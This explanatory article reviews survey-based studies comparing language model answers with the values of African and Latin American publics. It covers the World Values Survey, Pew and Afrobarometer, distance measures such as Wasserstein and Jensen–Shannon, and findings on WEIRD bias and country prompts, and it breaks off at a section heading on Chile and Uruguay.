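# How closely language model values match African and Latin American populations, as measured by surveys

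## The surveys and the ways a model is compared with a country

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of text to continue a piece of writing or reply to it. Since about 2022, researchers have studied which human populations the models' answers most resemble on matters of value, such as religion, family duty, authority and sexual morality. They usually give a model the same questions that interviewers have already put to national samples, then calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are. A value match is how close a model's answers come to those of a given population on a stated measure. In most of these studies, the models' answers are closest to those of rich Western publics and far from those of the few sub-Saharan African countries with comparable data. Results for Latin American countries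 are mixed, and some of these countries are close to the models.

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey (WVS), which includes an item on whether children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. In 2021 interviewers in Kenya put it to 1,266 adults, who could choose among five answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". According to the raw counts in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry for Kenya, *World Values Survey* (2023), 39.4 per cent agreed strongly, 43.2 per cent agreed, 10.3 per cent took the middle option and 6.6 per cent disagreed to some degree. To put the same item to a model, a researcher pastes the statement and the five lettered options into a prompt and asks for one letter. Suppose the model returns the letter for "agree" every time.

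Researchers then compare two answer distributions, the share of Kenyan respondents who chose each option and the share of the model's repeated answers, or of its answer probabilities, on each option. This method does not require the model to have convictions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-copied study of American opinion, explicitly treats models as reflecting the opinions of the people who helped to make them, not as having opinions of their own.

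### The questionnaires

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the WVS in 1981, building on a European survey. National teams repeat it about every five years, and most studies of language models use the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Its common questionnaire has 290 questions, 31 of them on the respondent's background. IHSN's list of the items used in Kenya includes questions on how important family, religion and work are in life, which qualities children should learn, whom respondents would not want as neighbours, whether divorce or abortion is ever justifiable, and how much respondents trust strangers, the courts and the army. Inglehart and Christian Welzel built their cultural map, a two-axis chart of countries, from a small subset of such items.

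According to the World Values Survey's description, the target population is everyone aged 18 or over living in a private household, whatever their citizenship or language. Teams draw a random national sample. Its minimum effective size is 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. Only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned samples below the minimum. Teams must translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population.

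The list of African countries is very short. The table of fieldwork in GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German social science archive, has 66 countries and territories in wave 7, and four of them lie in sub-Saharan Africa:

| Country | Interviews | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | December 2017 to January 2018 | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba |
| Ethiopia | February to March 2020 | Amharic, Oromo and "Tigris" (evidently Tigrinya) |
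| Zimbabwe | February to March 2020 | English, Shona, Ndebele |
| Kenya | May to June 2021 | Swahili |

The survey covers twelve Latin American countries: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Peru, Uruguay and Venezuela. It samples Puerto Rico, a United States territory, separately. Interviewers used Portuguese in Brazil and Spanish everywhere else, so no Latin American respondent answered in Quechua, Guaraní or a Mayan language.

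Any comparison of models with "Africa" on wave 7 therefore rests on four countries. They include the continent's two most populous, Nigeria and Ethiopia, but not South Africa or any French-speaking or Portuguese-speaking country. A model released in 2026 is also being compared with Nigerians interviewed more than eight years earlier and Uruguayans interviewed in early 2022. All the African and Latin American interviews took place face to face, while Americans answered online or by telephone, Canadians online and Australians by post. People tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer than on a screen, so some of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from the survey method.

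Studies also use different releases of the data, and many use a version with 64 countries. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice, the final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan, which makes no difference for Africa or Latin America.

Data from wave 8 do not seem to be public yet. Fieldwork began in January 2024, and the European University Institute library's *World Values Survey* guide lists seven waves as available and the eighth as still in collection. In a call for new investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) named Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Colombia among the countries under way or soon to start, while teams in Chile, Mexico and Peru were still looking for money. According to the call, each country's investigators have to raise the funds for their own fieldwork, and they see the new data before the public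 does. The funding requirement explains a good deal about the thin African coverage. South Africa has completed its interviews. Alexander (2022), in *TRACKING THE PULSE OF THE PEOPLE*, a project page that now carries a final report, describes 4,000 interviews in seven languages between October and December 2024, and expects the whole wave to finish by the end of 2028.

The second large source for studies of models is the Global Attitudes surveys, run by Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. These deal more with public affairs and less with private morals. Pew's *Social media and democracy around the world* page lists recent questions on whether social media harm democracy, how people rate China and whether artificial intelligence will cost jobs. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) describes national samples interviewed by telephone, face to face or online. The spring 2026 round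 covered 37 publics, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Pew did not ask every question everywhere; in Ghana and Kenya, for example, it did not ask people to place themselves between left and right.

Afrobarometer covers the continent far better. *AB@25*, a history of the network's first 25 years, counts more than 400,000 face-to-face interviews in 45 countries since 1999. Each national sample has 1,200 to 2,400 people, with a margin of error of two to three percentage points, and respondents choose the language. In Kenya, the seventh round offered English, Swahili, Kikuyu, Luo, Somali and Kamba, according to its codebook (Afrobarometer, 2022), while the WVS used only Swahili. Interviewers alternated between interviewing men and women, and had household members draw numbered cards to decide who would answer.

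Most Afrobarometer questions concern democracy, corruption, public services and poverty, though some touch on community life. In a later Kenyan round, catalogued by the World Bank, 67.6 per cent of 2,400 respondents agreed that their community was able to help abused or neglected children. A non-profit organisation in Santiago has run the Latin American counterpart, Latinobarómetro, since 1995. It surveys roughly 1,000 to 1,200 adults in each of up to 18 countries and also focuses on democracy, institutions and the economy. Neither survey includes Sweden or the United States, so researchers cannot use either one alone to tell whether a model is closer to a Western public than to a Ghanaian or Peruvian one.

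The questionnaire of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, grew out of attitude surveys that IBM gave its own staff around 1970. They asked what people want from a job, such as time for personal life or security of employment. Because everyone worked for the same firm, Hofstede attributed differences between offices to nationality. He used the answers to compute national scores, although the samples covered only IBM staff and did not represent each country's population. The best known score is the individualism index, which measures how far people put personal interests before those of their group. Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia share one set of published scores as "East Africa", and Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone share another as "West Africa". Researchers give a later version of the questionnaire to models and compare the resulting scores with the published ones.

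### Getting answers from a model

The simplest way to obtain a distribution is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers, which can vary because models usually pick each word partly at random. In *WORLDVALUESBENCH*, a test built from 239 WVS questions, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) instead pooled single calls across many descriptions of people. For example, to compare a model with city dwellers on one question, they compared the answers of 120 urban respondents with those from 120 model calls.

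Researchers can also read the distribution directly from the model's probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the answer options are labelled A to E, researchers take the probabilities of those five letters as the first token of the reply and rescale them to add up to one, which gives the model's answer distribution. Santurkar and colleagues used this method on 1,498 questions from Pew's American surveys. They left the option to refuse out of the distribution and compared refusals separately. The method requires access to the probabilities, which companies do not always give. It also tends to produce very lopsided results in models trained on human feedback, a stage in which people rate replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. One such OpenAI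 model put more than 99 per cent of its probability on approval of President Joe Biden, a level of agreement that no American group comes near.

For that reason, some researchers ask the model to state the percentages, in the form "option A: 30%, option B: 70%". *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models predict the answers of human groups, compared stated percentages with token probabilities. For models tuned to follow instructions, the stated percentages were consistently closer to the human data. But a stated percentage is a forecast about other people, so a model can forecast Kenyan opinion well even if its own unprompted answers resemble those of Danes. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) instead scores each of a set of fixed answers by how probable the model makes it, and averages over several paraphrases of the question because small changes of wording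 can move the result.

What stands in front of the question matters at least as much. Most studies use one or more of these:

- Default answers come from the bare question, with no country or person named.
- A country prompt contains an instruction to answer as a person from, say, Nigeria would.
- A persona prompt adds further traits, such as age, sex, education and income. Zhao and colleagues gave the country, whether the person lived in a town or the countryside, and the level of schooling.
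- A translated prompt changes the prompt language, so that the question itself arrives in Swahili or Spanish.

Default answers show what users get when they don't mention a country. Country and persona prompts test whether the model can reproduce a population's answers on request, which is partly a test of knowledge. Santurkar and colleagues tried three wordings of the persona prompt for American groups: a reply to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Most models' answers moved modestly towards those of the named group, but the groups that matched poorly by default still matched poorly.

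Translating survey questions makes the results harder to interpret, because a poor match in Hausa may reflect the model's weak Hausa rather than its values. To avoid confusing the two, Hu and colleagues kept every question in English, including those from Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. They therefore compared a model's answers to English questions with people's answers to questions in Swahili or Spanish.

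### Measuring the distance

Four measures recur in this research, and they can disagree sharply about the same data.

Correlation across questions measures whether a country's average answers and a model's average answers rise and fall together over many questions. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and ignores any constant gap between the two. If a country averages 2, 4 and 6 on three ten-point questions and the model averages 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1, although the model is three points too high on every question.

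*Distance between means* is the gap between the two averages on one question, or a combination of such gaps across many questions. It captures the three points that correlation misses, but not how people's answers spread around the average.

*Wasserstein distance.* Picture each distribution as a pile of sand along the answer scale. The distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the share of sand moved times the number of steps it travels. Santurkar and colleagues turn it into a similarity between 0 and 1 by dividing by the longest possible journey and subtracting the result from one:

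similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and N the number of options. They then average over all the questions.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence.* This compares the two distributions option by option. Call them P and Q, and let M be the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where p, q and m are the shares on each option and the sums run over all options. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Studies often report one minus the divergence, as a similarity.

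If a country splits 90 to 10 on a yes-or-no question and a model splits 40 to 60, the average of the two is 65 to 35. The first sum, which compares the country with that average, is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.65) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.35), or about 0.242. The second, which compares the model with it, is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.65) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.35), or about 0.186. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.21, which gives a similarity of about 0.79.

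That similarity sounds like a fair match, even though the model's majority is on the opposite side from the country's. A 50/50 split would score higher, with a similarity of about 0.85 to the same country. Some software returns the square root of the divergence, here 0.46, which would lower the model's similarity to 0.54 for the same data.

A second example shows that two sets of answers can have the same average but very different spreads. Kenyan answers about satisfaction with life cover the whole scale from 1 to 10. IHSN lists 111 people who answered 1, 171 who answered 10 and a broad hump in the middle, and the average of the valid answers is 5.875. A hypothetical model that answers 6 in seven runs out of eight and 5 in the other has the same average. The distance between means would therefore show a perfect match, even though the model never gives a very low or very high answer. The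 table sets this case beside the yes-or-no question and the item on ill parents. In all three cases, the model answers are invented and the Kenyan figures leave out missing answers.

| Question | Country | Model | Gap between means, as a share of the scale | Wasserstein similarity | One minus Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 90/10 | 40/60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Duty to an ill parent | Kenya | always "agree" | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
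| Satisfaction with life | Kenya | 6, sometimes 5 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The model with the reversed majority is the best match of the three by Jensen–Shannon and the worst by Wasserstein, because Jensen–Shannon penalises a model heavily for options it never picks, however close they are to the ones it does pick. Zhao and colleagues object that if every person answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 get the same Jensen–Shannon score. Their objection seems right for ordered scales, which make up most of the WVS. It does not apply to questions whose options have no order, such as a choice among national goals, where there are no steps for Wasserstein to measure. Wasserstein also assumes that the step from "agree strongly" to "agree" is as long as the step from "agree" to the middle, which nobody has established.

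How researchers summarise results across many questions can matter as much as the measure they use. Zhao and colleagues counted the questions on which a model came within a set distance of the human answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, came within 0.2 on 75 per cent of the questions but within 0.1 on only a third. A similarity of 0.8 therefore means little without a reference point. Santurkar and colleagues used the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Hu and colleagues built a reference point into their score, on which 0 is the result of spreading guesses evenly over the options and 100 is a perfect prediction. The best of the 45 models they tested scored 40.8. Most claims about Africa and Latin America depend on ranking countries, and an evenly spread model will rank close to any divided public and far from any united one, regardless of the values of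 either.

### WEIRD populations and training text

The psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the label WEIRD in 2010 for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They argued that psychology had drawn nearly all its experimental subjects from these societies, often American undergraduates, and had generalized the results to humanity, even though these people fall at one end of the human range on many tests. Language model researchers adopted the term because they suspected a similar bias in models. The label is more a shorthand than a measurement, and it fits Latin America awkwardly, since several countries there are Western by language and religion, democratic and urban, but not especially rich.

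The usual explanation for a WEIRD tilt starts with the training text. Models learn mostly from the web, books and computer code. English accounts for more than two-fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. Spanish accounts for around a twentieth, and Swahili, Hausa and Amharic for tiny fractions of one per cent each. A model trained to predict such text picks up the opinions that recur in it, and people in rich countries wrote most of it. On this account, models should match Latin America more closely than sub-Saharan Africa, because far more of Latin Americans' writing is online in languages that are common in the training text.

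Language explains only part of the mismatch, because people who write online differ from their neighbours. The WVS interviews farmers and market traders at home and records whether they can read. People who cannot read contribute almost no text to a training set, whether they live in Kenya or the United States, but they make up a larger share of Kenya's population.

Training on human feedback may be a second cause of the mismatch. Santurkar and colleagues compared models before and after that stage and found that it moved the models' answers towards those of more liberal, better educated and wealthier Americans. Their data cover only the United States, and the models date from 2023 or before. If feedback has a similar effect across countries, it would move a model's answers away from those of most of the Kenyan sample even if the training text were perfectly balanced. It is hard for outside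 researchers to separate the effects of training text and feedback, because the leading developers publish neither the text nor the ratings they collect.

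## The 2023 Harvard study that placed GPT among 65 nations

In September 2023, five researchers at Harvard University's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology posted *Which Humans?*, an early and widely read comparison of a language model with the populations surveyed in the WVS. Atari, Xue and colleagues objected to reports that called models "human-like" without specifying which humans. The senior author, Joseph Henrich, had helped coin the label WEIRD. The team treated GPT, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT, as if it were one more country in wave 7.

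After cleaning, the researchers' survey data covered 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sent the survey questions to GPT through OpenAI's API and sampled 1,000 answers to each, roughly the size of a national sample. After they cleaned GPT's answers too, they had 262 variables to compare. Because all 1,000 answers came from one model, their variation does not reflect differences in age, income or belief, as it would among 1,000 Ethiopians.

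Atari and colleagues put all the variables on a common scale and computed the distance between every pair of countries, with GPT included. They then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins the nearest cases first and merges the resulting groups step by step. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to a group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Uruguay's closeness is surprising, though it and Chile also score close in some later tests. The pattern was similar when the team repeated the comparison on six separate sets of questions, including trust, happiness and economic values. GPT was especially close to the WEIRD countries on political attitudes.

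*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), an article based on an interview with Mohammad Atari, names Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as GPT's nearest neighbours. It leaves out the United States and Uruguay, which ranked just ahead of the group containing those four countries in *Which Humans?*, the 2023 paper by Atari and colleagues. The article may be describing the paper's two-dimensional map. Flattening 262 variables into two dimensions distorts some of the distances, so a country's neighbours on the map need not be its neighbours in the full data. A revision of the paper is a less likely explanation, because Henrich's publications page still listed it as a 2023 preprint in August 2026 and the archive that hosts it has only version 1.

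### How the correlation of −0.70 arises

The figure other researchers quote most often from the paper is a correlation of −0.70, which the team calculated in two stages. For each of the 65 nations, they first correlated the country's average answers on all the variables with GPT's answers. The resulting coefficient serves as that country's value match.

In the second stage they compared these coefficients with each country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the 65 nations. *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure, adapting it from a statistic in population genetics. It compares how much answers differ between two countries with how much they differ within each, and it is 0 when the two publics answer alike. The correlation between value match and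 cultural distance was −0.70. Countries culturally farther from the United States tended to have patterns of answers less like GPT's. The rank correlation was −0.72, and the relationship also held in a model that accounted for similarity between neighbouring countries.

In the abstract, the researchers link the −0.70 correlation to "cognitive psychological tasks", but it comes from the survey answers. It is also somewhat circular, because each country's distance from the United States and its match with GPT both come from the same survey programme. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the distances from the 2005 and 2010 waves of the WVS, according to *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a later re-analysis that reuses the measure. If GPT answers roughly as Americans do, its match with other countries will almost automatically fall as their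 distance from the Americans grows. The correlation is therefore good evidence that GPT's answers have something in common with American ones, but weaker evidence for a general law about culture.

Atari and colleagues also correlated the value match with three measures of development that do not come from the WVS:

| Country measure | Correlation with the GPT–human match |
|---|---|
| United Nations Human Development Index | 0.85 |
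| Income per head (logarithm of GDP) | 0.85 |
| Share of people who use the internet | 0.69 |

Based on the squared correlations, cultural distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation between countries in how closely GPT matches them, and income or human development for about 72 per cent. The comparison is rough because the sets of countries may differ, but wealth appears to predict the match at least as well as cultural likeness to the United States does. This matters for the Latin American countries that are Western but not rich.

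### The triad and self-concept tasks

The team added two short tasks from cross-cultural psychology. In the triad task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. Psychologists call it analytic thinking when people pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, and holistic thinking when people pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. They find holistic thinking more often outside WEIRD populations. Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 triads 1,100 times. Its share of holistic answers was closest to those of participants from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

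The comparison covered 31 human populations. Thirty had done the task on yourmorals.org, a psychology website whose visitors do not represent their countries. Researchers had individually interviewed the other population, the Mapuche, an Indigenous people of southern Chile and Argentina, using a similar version of the task. The Mapuche are the only Indigenous Latin American group that the paper singles out, and the WVS does not sample them separately. Any gap between them and the other populations combines the effect of culture with the effect of using an interview instead of a web form.

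For the self-concept task, the team asked GPT, again 1,100 times, to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, such as being athletic or hard-working, while people elsewhere more often name family ties and social roles. GPT mostly listed personal traits. Because the prompt asked about an average person, the result reflects how GPT describes people in general, most of whom do not live in WEIRD countries.

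### WEIRD values or a profile of its own

One interpretation of these results is that GPT absorbed the values of rich Western publics from text that those publics mostly wrote. Atari and colleagues favour this interpretation, which they summarise as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". Another is that GPT's answers form a profile that no population shares, though it is closer to WEIRD countries than to others.

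A ranking of countries by their distance from the model doesn't show whether the model is close to any of them. Suppose all human populations lie on a flat sheet of paper, and the point directly beneath the model is 3 units from the United States and 8 from Ethiopia. If the model is on the sheet, those are its actual distances. If it is 10 units above the sheet, Pythagoras' theorem gives √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4, for the United States and √(8² + 10²), or about 12.8, for Ethiopia. The United States is still the nearest, but the model is now far from every population, and an American would find its answers only slightly more familiar than an Ethiopian would. The correlation of −0.70 has the same limitation, because it would not change if every country's match with the model were lower by the same amount.

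The paper contains some evidence that GPT is an outlier among human populations. Atari and colleagues ran a principal components analysis, which replaces the 262 variables with new axes, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. GPT again fell near the WEIRD countries on the first two axes, which captured 34.3 per cent of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth. The researchers concluded that GPT is "indeed an outlier with respect to human populations", with WEIRD countries as its closest neighbours, although the discussion that follows is almost entirely about WEIRD bias.

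*Machine Bias* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025), a paper by sociologists, makes the strongest case that language models are outliers. It found that models' answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, and that the direction of this "machine bias" changes at random from one topic to the next. If this is right, a model doesn't consistently lean towards any group, and whichever public happens to be near its usual answer on a topic will look like a match.

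da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, re-ran that study and describe its design. It covered Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, three waves of the WVS, and four questions, on happiness, left–right position, religious attendance and trust. Boelaert and colleagues sorted respondents into 687 small groups (639 for the political question) by country, survey year, sex, age, education, work and marital status. They then gave the models a persona prompt for each group, written as an interview, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's. Three results support the idea of machine bias:

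- Most of the models' predictions were mediocre or worse. They were less accurate than a simple statistical model based on demographic traits and only slightly better than randomly shuffled survey answers.
- The models barely changed their answers from group to group. On happiness, the median distance between two human groups was 0.115. Between the answers of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for the same groups it was 0.033.
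- A group's distance from the model's average answer explained much of the error for that group, up to 95 per cent of its variation. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question it explained more than the demographic traits did.

This is good evidence against using models as stand-ins for respondents, but weaker evidence against the WEIRD interpretation. A bias that looks random over four questions can still lean in one direction over 262. The study also included no African country and only one from Latin America, so it was unlikely to detect a gap between rich and poor parts of the world.

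In *Whose Values Prevail?* (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2025), Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tested the two ideas on a much wider set of countries. They put 47 WVS questions on social values to GPT-3.5 Instruct and compared its answer probabilities with the answers of people in 64 countries, again using Wasserstein distance. They chose this older model because GPT-4 tended to give extreme probabilities and refused more often. They then scored each country separately on the five parts of the WEIRD label, using, for example, average years of schooling for "educated" and national income per head for "rich".

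When the prompt named no country, the model's distance from a country shrank as each of the five scores rose. Because rich, Western countries also tend to be educated and democratic, the team entered all five scores into one regression to separate their effects. Only income (standardised coefficient −0.47) and being Western (−0.32) remained significant. The model also matched Russia and the main East Asian societies fairly well. Some Latin American countries fell into the same well-matched cluster as the United States and parts of Western Europe.

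Qi and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that the errors are random across countries. They also suggest that "Western" is a wrong, or at least incomplete, description of the pattern. But the researchers compared distances between countries, so the geometry of the hovering model applies to their study too, and an outlier could produce the same regression.

### Why the closest country may not be close

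Some of the apparent closeness reflects how evenly answers are spread across the options rather than shared values. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 39 models with multiple-choice questions and found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers. Once they corrected for this, the models' answers tended towards an even spread. They could then predict which American groups a model would seem to resemble from how evenly each group's own answers were spread, regardless of the model's training data. A model with evenly spread answers therefore ranks close to any public whose opinions are divided. Newer models that give nearly all their probability to one option would tend to rank close to publics that largely agree on that option.

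An experiment with Nigerian personas shows that a small distance between a model's values and a population's can be misleading. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) told an OpenAI model to answer as a person of a given age, sex and nationality, using eight nationalities in all, and asked an open question about that person's most important beliefs. A second program rated how much each reply agreed with WVS statements about God, obedience, abortion, national pride and authority, and these ratings placed the reply on a scale from traditional to secular values. The team then measured the average error for each nation and how much of the variation between age and sex groups the model's replies explained.

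| Nation | Average error | Share of group differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.16 | 44% |
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 1% |
| United States | 0.62 | 80% |
| Germany | 1.45 | 41% |
| Japan | 2.18 | 8% |

By average error, the model was closer to Nigeria than to the United States, the reverse of the usual ranking. This was because its replies leaned towards tradition for every nationality, which put them close to the answers of traditional publics. Within Nigeria, the replies did not usefully indicate which groups were more traditional than others, so the small average error is not evidence of accuracy about Nigerians in particular.

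Even when a model's answers are closest overall to those of WEIRD countries, they can fall outside the range of nearly all human publics on particular subjects. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable various acts are on a scale from 1 to 10, in the languages used for the surveys. Its answers best matched those of English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers on divorce, abortion and homosexuality clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries, as the WEIRD reading would predict. But its answers on cheating on taxes, dodging fares, taking bribes and claiming benefits dishonestly were close to "never justifiable" in every language, and stricter than those of most publics, rich or poor. Its answers on political violence were generally more permissive than the publics'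 answers.

Both readings therefore seem partly right, depending on the subject. WEIRD values describe the models' answers on sexual and family morality reasonably well. The strictness about fares and taxes looks more like a result of how companies train models to behave, though Vicario and colleagues did not test its cause. More text from Ethiopia or Bolivia might reduce the part of the gap that comes from unbalanced training data, but it would do little about a trait that separates the model from everyone.

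### Newer models

Atari told MacAndrew that the team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, with largely unchanged results, though the interview includes no figures. A study by other researchers, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to WEIRD populations, while BLOOM, an open model trained on many languages, and the Chinese model Qwen leaned less toward them.

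Models from 2026 still show both the Western tilt and the lack of human variety. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models prompted for the answers of a "typical person" gave results that fell among the Catholic countries of Europe on the cultural map. Even when prompts included countries or demographic traits, the answers varied far less than those of real respondents.

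da Silva and colleagues applied the machine-bias test to several recent models, among them Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Counting each combination of model version, question and way of collecting answers, they had 164 cases. The typical accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, which sounds high. But simply predicting the overall survey average for every group, with no regard to age, country or anything else, did as well or better in 157 of the 164. Terra did improve on an old GPT-3 model in one respect. In 109 of 120 comparisons it was better at reproducing which groups resemble one another and which differ. Its average answers were nearer to the survey's in only 54 of the 120, about what one would expect if nothing had changed.

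The most direct recent evidence on an African country comes from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The researchers gave the models ten personal dilemmas, on topics such as marriage, gender roles and authority at work, set in ten countries. They scored 840 replies for individualism and compared them with each country's wave 7 survey answers. On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the public. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, followed by India, at 0.82. Japan was the only country where the replies were less individualist than the public, which the researchers attributed to the models repeating an outdated stereotype of Japanese tradition.

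## Pew and World Values questions, and why some Latin American countries score close

Three months before the Harvard preprint, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, compared one of their own models with public opinion around the world. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combined 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from wave 7 of the WVS to form GlobalOpinionQA, a set that other researchers have since reused. Because Pew supplied 86 per cent of the questions, the set leans towards public affairs. When the team had the model sort the questions by topic, most fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries".

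*Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which reuses the set, counts 138 countries in it. The true number is probably lower, since one entry is "India (Current national sample)", which suggests that some countries appear more than once. Pew's questions also vary by country, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions.

### Three ways of asking Claude

The model was an early version of Claude. Anthropic trained it mostly on English text, and most of the people who rated its replies were North American. Anthropic also used Constitutional AI, in which the model revises its own replies according to written principles. Some of these principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged perspectives from outside the United States.

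Durmus and colleagues put the questions to the model in three ways. The default prompt contained only the question and its options. The country prompt named one of six countries and asked how someone from there would answer. For the third condition, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, none of which is a main language of sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5.

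In each condition, the researchers took the model's answer distribution from its token probabilities. The similarity score for a question is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is normally the square root of the divergence, and a country's score is the average over all its questions. This measure ignores any order among the answer options. *Group Preference Optimization* defends it by saying that the options generally have no order, but in both sample questions that Durmus and colleagues print, the options run from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

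By default, the model's answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Shuffling the answer options made little difference. The paper gives no separate score for any African country, but African countries are among those whose opinions resembled the model's less. The model's answers were also far more concentrated on a single option than any public's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians preferred it.

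*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared nine open models with public opinion in seven countries, including Nigeria and Brazil, before and after the models were tuned on human preferences. It used 245 of the more divisive questions in the set. Before tuning, the answers from Meta's Llama matched Nigerians' 2.5 per cent more than Americans'. After tuning, the chat version's answers matched Americans' 3.5 per cent more than Nigerians', and every other model also went from a closer match with Nigerians to a closer match with Americans. Tuning did not noticeably change how closely the models matched Brazilians relative to Americans.

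This suggests that tuning, and not only the training text, makes models' answers differ from Nigerians'. But untuned models tend to spread their answers evenly over the options, so their agreement with Nigeria before tuning may show only that Nigerians were divided on these questions. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. Both results could hold if most of the shift happens early in tuning, but neither team tested that.

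### Country prompts and stereotypes

When the prompt named a country, the model's answers became more similar to that country's than to any other's. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

Durmus and colleagues warn that the country prompt's apparent success may come from the model repeating stereotypes. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. By default, the model gave that option a probability of 0.8 per cent. When the prompt asked about someone from Russia, the model gave "unacceptable" 73.9 per cent and "acceptable" only 0.5 per cent, although 42.1 per cent of Russians chose "acceptable". Its written reply referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.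 The researchers suggest that the training data contained too little text about particular countries for the model to learn more than superficial associations. If so, the problem should be worse for Ethiopia or Guatemala than for Russia, although the paper's examples come only from Russia, China and Turkey.

Newer models still respond unevenly to country prompts. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models and compared the answers with those of 13 publics, including Kenya, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. They asked the models either to answer as a person from the country or to predict how such a person would answer. The second wording is close to the one Durmus and colleagues used. Without either request, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 0.34 away from the publics on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Role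 play reduced the gap to 0.31, and prediction reduced it to 0.27, about four-fifths of its original size. The choice of wording made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kenya and Colombia were consistently among the countries that gained most from the prediction prompt. This is partly because their publics' answers on prominent social values differ visibly from the models' default answers, which leaves more room for improvement. The gains came mainly on religion, gender roles and work, while the models still had difficulty with trust in institutions and views of democracy. The Kenyan comparison uses people interviewed in English, although the survey's published language lists include only Swahili for Kenya.

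For the older GPT-3.5 Instruct, Qi and colleagues found that naming the country slightly improved the match across 64 countries. It reduced the advantage of rich and Western countries but did not remove it.

### Chile, Uruguay and the rest of the region

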